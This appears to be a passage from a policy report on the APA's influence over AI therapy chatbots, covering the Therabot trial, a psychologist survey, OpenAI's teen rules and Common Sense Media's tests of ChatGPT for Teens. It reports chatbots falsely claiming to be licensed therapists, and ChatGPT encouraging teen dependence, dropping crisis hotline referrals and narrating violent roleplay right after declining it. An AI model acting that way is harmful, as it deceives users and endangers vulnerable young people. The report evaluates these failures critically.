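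Psychologists also use AI themselves to draft progress notes, search research literature and practise on simulated patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the APA's psychotherapy division that is expressly not APA policy. This shows that psychologists are not hostile to the technology, but it does not disprove the charge of protectionism, because a profession can benefit from software that does its paperwork and still lose work to software that does its job. Illinois and Nevada allow AI to do therapists' paperwork but forbid it to provide therapy.

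The shortage of therapists weakens the motive, at least for now. Longe writes that 7 million Floridians live in areas short of mental health professionals and that the state needs about 500 more practitioners. If a psychologist has 25 appointments a week and 10 people waiting for one, the first 10 patients who leave for a chatbot don't reduce the psychologist's income, because someone on the list takes each place. Income is threatened when the waiting list runs out, or when insurers decide that a chatbot is good enough and pay less for human therapists, and a professional association can foresee both.

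### Is clinicians' involvement a safeguard or a source of work?

The APA says it would welcome better tools, and its conditions for them usually include involving psychologists. Evans told Scientific American that psychologists are "not opposed" to building on the technology, but that nothing on the market yet has the necessary expertise and safety. Companies that accept the APA's conditions will need psychologists to design and monitor their products. The APA has also launched a "digital badge" programme, which rates the scientific backing and privacy of mental health tools, including AI products. The APA therefore judges products that may compete with its members or provide them with work.

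The conflict of interest doesn't make the APA's advice wrong. People who have treated suicidal patients probably know things about a crisis that software engineers don't. But the conflict matters more when the APA demands that clinicians take part than when it demands evidence that a product works, such as a randomised trial or an independent audit. Any company whose product passes can meet the demand for evidence, while requiring clinicians guarantees them work whether or not their presence helps.

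Monitoring has the larger effect on access. If a clinician must watch every conversation, the number of clinicians limits the number of users, and chatbots were supposed to relieve the shortage of clinicians. A rule that a clinician must review only the conversations flagged for risk would restrict access far less.

Cooper and colleagues go further than Evans, arguing that AI should never replace psychologists. They say the reason "is not that the technology is immature" but that therapy depends on human capacities, and they cite research linking a good relationship with the therapist to good results. But if a chatbot is unacceptable because it isn't human, no trial result could make it acceptable. Evans objects that today's products are not good enough, and a trial could answer that objection.

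### What the Dartmouth trial found

Researchers at Dartmouth College ran the trial that critics of the bans cite most and published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The trial tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot they had built and trained for therapy. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned about half to use Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list.

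Therabot's users improved more than people on the waiting list. On average, symptoms fell by 51 percent among users with depression and by 31 percent among those with anxiety. Some people recover without help, so the chatbot did not cause all of that improvement. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients in other studies rate their bond with a human therapist.

Comparing Therabot with a waiting list suits the access argument, because many people would otherwise have to wait for care. The comparison cannot show that Therabot is as good as a psychologist, because the trial did not compare the two. The trial also provides little evidence about ChatGPT or Character.AI, because the researchers designed Therabot for treatment, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a user seemed to be at risk. The trial enrolled no minors, so it cannot settle what a 14-year-old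 should use.

Advocates have overstated the evidence. Longe describes Dartmouth's results, then cites a 48 percent fall in depression and a 43 percent fall in anxiety from a second study, which the article does not name. By the end, the article presents those figures as what the technology "can" do for Floridians.

Still, Therabot is close to the supervised, expert-built tool that Wright hopes for, and strict laws could keep such tools from patients. R Street argues that in Illinois a licensed professional could not oversee a study in which people with mental health needs used one. The sponsors of SB 903 put a product called Therabot first on their list of "AI Therapists". If they meant Dartmouth's chatbot, they were warning legislators about one of the few products that have been tested in a randomised trial.

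### What psychologists told the APA

Most of the APA's own evidence on chatbots in therapy comes from psychologists. The APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes an online survey from April 2026. The APA emailed a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed psychologists, and 1,242 responded, which it reports as a 6.3 percent completion rate. Random selection is a strength, but so few replied that the results may overrepresent psychologists who were already worried about AI.

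| What psychologists reported | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Had talked with patients who used AI to self-diagnose | 39% | All |
| Had patients who used AI as an additional mental health professional | 35% | All |
| Patients felt supported or validated by a chatbot | 68% | Those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots |
| Patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills | 41% | Same group |
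| Patients were becoming dependent to some degree | 36% | Same group |
| Patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions | 15% | Same group |
| Chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs | 97% | All |
| Felt optimistic that chatbots will help when no professional is available | 40% | All |

These are percentages of psychologists, not patients. If 100 psychologists had 30 patients each, and 15 of the psychologists had one patient with delusions, that would be 15 percent of the psychologists but only 0.5 percent of the patients. The survey also can't show whether a chatbot caused the delusions. The near-unanimous answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost anyone could agree that chatbots "may" do harm "inadvertently".

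The APA published the favourable answers along with the alarming ones, so the results do not read like propaganda. For example, 54 percent of the psychologists were comfortable with some patients using chatbots. Only 24 percent thought patients would one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals. This suggests that most do not expect to lose out to chatbots, though people are often poor judges of whether a machine can replace them.

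### What to do with a conflict of interest

A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. A dentist who earns money from fillings can still be right that a tooth is decayed. The same standard applies to the technology companies that opposed SB 903, and to the APA's partnership with OpenAI, which gives the APA a different kind of interest.

It is sensible to ask which of the APA's claims depend on trusting psychologists. Its complaint that chatbots claim false credentials doesn't, because a journalist and a consumer group independently found chatbots doing this. Its claim that chatbots need supervision by a clinician does depend on that trust, and would also bring psychologists the most work.

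Researchers could test whether clinician supervision helps by giving adults the same therapy chatbot and randomly assigning some of them to have a clinician review their conversations. Everyone would need the same emergency safeguards, and the people measuring the results should not know who was in which group. If the reviewed group did better, the APA would have a good answer to the charge of protectionism. If the two groups did equally well and were equally safe, the APA should stop asking for routine supervision of such tools, even though its members would lose work.

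## Which decisions by companies and regulators can be traced to the APA?

Companies and governments rarely explain their decisions fully, and in 2025 the APA was one of many groups demanding safeguards. The evidence for its influence on a decision falls into three grades. A decision is "credited" if the people who made it name the APA as a contributor. It is "matching" if it does something the APA had asked for but also had other causes. Any other decision has "no visible link" to the APA.

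These grades measure the evidence for the APA's influence, which can overstate or understate the influence itself. A company facing lawsuits has reason to advertise a respected adviser who changed very little, and a legislator's aide can copy an idea from testimony without mentioning it. Dates can rule out an APA document as the source of an idea if the document was written later.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

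OpenAI provides the best-documented case. In December 2025 it added the U18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the published document on how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that the APA had reviewed an early draft and "offered important insights for the long term".

That earns the grade "credited", although OpenAI did not say what the APA recommended or what changed as a result. The phrase "for the long term" may mean that OpenAI left some suggestions for later. The announcement includes a statement in which Evans calls for adult supervision and precautions suited to young people's development but does not endorse the principles. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI developed the principles "in collaboration with" the APA, which is more than OpenAI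 claimed.

OpenAI's principles resemble the APA's June 2025 advisory. OpenAI committed to putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships, treating teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and being transparent. The advisory had asked for age-appropriate safeguards, reminders that the user is talking to a bot, and prompts to seek out real people. Gallagher reports that it also warned about characters that present themselves as friends. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, the new rules barred first-person romantic or sexual roleplay with minors, even in fiction.

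OpenAI's protections end at 18, while the APA's advisory covers people up to 25. The APA also wanted rigorous testing and long-term research, which instructions for a chatbot's replies cannot provide.

The resemblance is weak evidence that the APA shaped the rules, because almost any child psychologist or cautious lawyer would have suggested similar ones. OpenAI also wrote that the principles had already guided its work on teen safety, including the parental controls it launched in September 2025, the month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. OpenAI credits the APA's review, but the evidence shows only that the content of the rules resembles the APA's advice.

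### Did ChatGPT follow the rules?

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features that it switches on for users it believes to be 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* lists the U18 Principles among the foundations of the launch. Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, then tested whether ChatGPT behaved as promised.

*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the findings of the Youth AI Safety Institute, the Common Sense unit that did the work. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers ran these on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

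| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any resource (hotline, professional or general medical) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT missed 23 percent of warranted referrals before the launch and more than 25 percent after it. The institute stressed the later figure, but the difference of three percentage points is about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is more worrying. On prompts about depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63 percent to 3 percent.

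Replies that mention a trusted adult became more common, as they should under OpenAI's commitment to real-world support, which the APA had also asked for. However, the institute could not separate the effect of the teen settings from any change in the underlying model between July and September. OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that its own larger data showed more hotline resources reaching under-18s during the period. The two findings could both be true, because the number of resources OpenAI displays can rise when more teenagers bring up a crisis, while the institute measured replies to a fixed set of prompts.

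ChatGPT also continued to talk like a friend. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", both before and after the launch. It named a favourite colour and agreed to talk all night, though it added a note about sleep. The institute considers such replies contrary to the principles, but the text it quotes is narrower. In that text, OpenAI told the model not to "initiate relational framing" and not to claim consciousness, and answering a teenager's friendly question does not clearly do either.

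Violent roleplay is a clearer breach. The updated rules forbid it in the first person for minors, even when it is not graphic. ChatGPT declined to act out a scene with an armed woman who was threatening to harm herself, then began narrating it in the next sentence. It did refuse explicit romantic and sexual roleplay throughout. OpenAI has since reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published a month after the tests ended.

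Two of the institute's other findings are open to dispute. On more than a dozen new accounts, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only some hours after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many were in each group, so readers cannot tell how many of the missing alerts were real failures. An older test account did produce two alerts after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the topic.

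The other dispute is about age estimation. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched on the teen protections. OpenAI told Fried that its system can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age and applies some extra protections in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the system fails, but two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to go without the full protections.

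The November 2025 advisory asked for reminders to take breaks, but OpenAI had already introduced them that August, so it did not get the idea from the advisory. In tests using nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw only two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. An hour into one conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT displayed a request to rate it on the App Store.

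*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense as saying that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. This fits the friendly chat but not the crisis replies, where some got better and others got worse. Even if the APA's review improved the written rules on friendship, teenagers may not have noticed a difference in the chat.

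### The partnership and its missing terms

The APA was already working with OpenAI when the tests came out. In *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (6 August 2026), OpenAI announced plans for parent guides and for materials to help clinicians and school psychologists recognise overreliance on AI. The two organisations also plan to bring together teenagers, families and professionals to discuss how young people use AI, and have already co-hosted one such meeting.

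Most of this work is aimed at the people around the product. OpenAI wrote that the work "can help inform stronger safeguards" over time, but did not promise the APA any power to approve or block a feature. It also did not disclose how long the partnership will last, whether it pays the APA, or whether the APA may publish findings that embarrass the company.

OpenAI has dealt with independence more openly in a separate programme of grants on teenage development. One criterion is that projects can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products". OpenAI also says it may prefer research that involves ChatGPT.

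Some researchers distrusted such arrangements before the partnership existed. In a criticism published by the University of California, Riverside (UCR School of Education, 2025), scientists who study developmental psychology and AI accepted that OpenAI had recruited "genuinely credible scientists" but objected that the advice was "closed-door", and they dismissed the company's mental health grants as a fig leaf. They were criticising OpenAI, not the APA, but their objection to private advice also applies to the APA's review of the U18 Principles, because the public cannot see which of the APA's comments OpenAI rejected.

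An organization can still criticize a company that funds it. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. In January 2026, it also announced that it was joining forces with OpenAI on a youth AI safety measure. Nine months later, it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off the chatbot. Common Sense Media let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but stated that the company had no say over its findings or ratings.

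The APA and OpenAI could publish a similar rule in a paragraph and disclose any payments. Until they do, legislators who hear the APA testify about chatbots should ask whether OpenAI, which makes the most popular one, is paying the APA.

### Character.AI

Responding to the APA's complaint in The New York Times in February 2025, a Character.AI spokeswoman pointed to a warning, added to the usual disclaimer, on characters labelled as psychologists, therapists or doctors. It told users not to rely on these characters for professional advice. The warning only partly addressed the complaint, since the characters could still claim to be licensed.

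The dates suggest that the lawsuits influenced Character.AI more than Evans's letter to the FTC did. The company announced a revised disclaimer in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, about two months before Evans wrote the letter. On 12 December, within days of the Texas families' suit, it announced more protections, including a separate model for teenagers. Evans's letter discussed that suit, so it was sent at most a few days before the announcement, which left very little time to build a new model. The warnings match the APA's concern about chatbots posing as therapists, but the APA probably did not cause them.

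The company announced a much larger change on 29 October 2025, saying it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It cited "recent news reports" and regulators' questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It also mentioned feedback from safety experts and parents, but did not name the APA.

That reasoning is close to what Prinstein had told senators six weeks earlier, that the relationship with a chatbot can itself be harmful. But the APA had not asked for minors to lose access, and Character.AI had more pressing reasons to act. Families were suing it, and in June the Consumer Federation of America had led a complaint to regulators about its therapist characters. The FTC had demanded information from it in September, and a day before the announcement two senators proposed a ban on companions for minors. There is no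 visible link between the APA and the decision. The APA may have contributed indirectly if it helped persuade the FTC to act and the company acted because of the FTC's inquiry, but both steps are uncertain.

### The FTC

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. This was nine months after Evans's letter and seven months after the presentation to the FTC's panel. The FTC used a power that lets it collect information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

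The orders partly match Evans's request for an investigation. But the letter's main complaint was that chatbots deceive people about their credentials, while the FTC concentrated on chatbots that act as friends and confidants. The FTC's announcement of the orders did not mention the APA.

In August, between the letter and the FTC's orders, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. A coalition of 44 attorneys general then warned AI companies about harm to children, and Raine's parents sued OpenAI. The list of companies that received the orders fits these events better than it fits a letter prompted by two suits against Character.AI. The APA may have helped to put the subject on the FTC's agenda, but the agency would have had ample reason to send the orders without the APA.

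The link is even weaker for the subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic that the FTC confirmed in October 2026. CBS News reported that they concern possible consumer protection violations, and they reportedly seek documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those subjects are too general to trace to the APA's letter.

### California and Congress

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue.

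These rules match the APA's requests for disclosure, crisis support and breaks. But state senator Steve Padilla's bill already included periodic reminders when he introduced it in January 2025, five months before the APA's first AI advisory. Only the December letter came early enough to have influenced that version, and it was mainly about false credentials. Garcia campaigned for the bill, and the law does not name the APA. California's ban on AI systems that imply they hold a health care licence is closer to the APA's original complaint. The California Medical Association and a health workers' union sponsored that ban.

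In Congress, the timing is more consistent with APA influence. Prinstein testified before a subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Republican, whose senior Democrat was Richard Durbin. Within two weeks, the two senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. Wright had asked the House for clear rules on liability the same month.

In October, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. The original bill would forbid chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals, as Prinstein had asked. It would also ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages, neither of which the APA had requested.

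Both bills partly match the APA's recommendations, and its testimony at the hearing could plausibly have influenced the senators who wrote them. But Garcia and Raine's father testified at the same hearing. A bill that lets families sue responds to the parents' testimony at least as directly as to the psychologist's, and so does a ban on the kind of product that Garcia blames for her son's death. The clause on false credentials is the most likely to reflect the APA's influence, although the Consumer Federation had made the same complaint.

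### Paediatricians

Other health bodies have less to gain than OpenAI from using the APA's name. The American Academy of Pediatrics credits the APA by name and lists both AI advisories in its resources for clinicians who counsel families about chatbots. It describes the June advisory as containing "evidence-based recommendations".

It is also a small decision. Listing the recommendations did not make them the academy's own rules, and a list of links does not show how many paediatricians read them or change their advice to parents.
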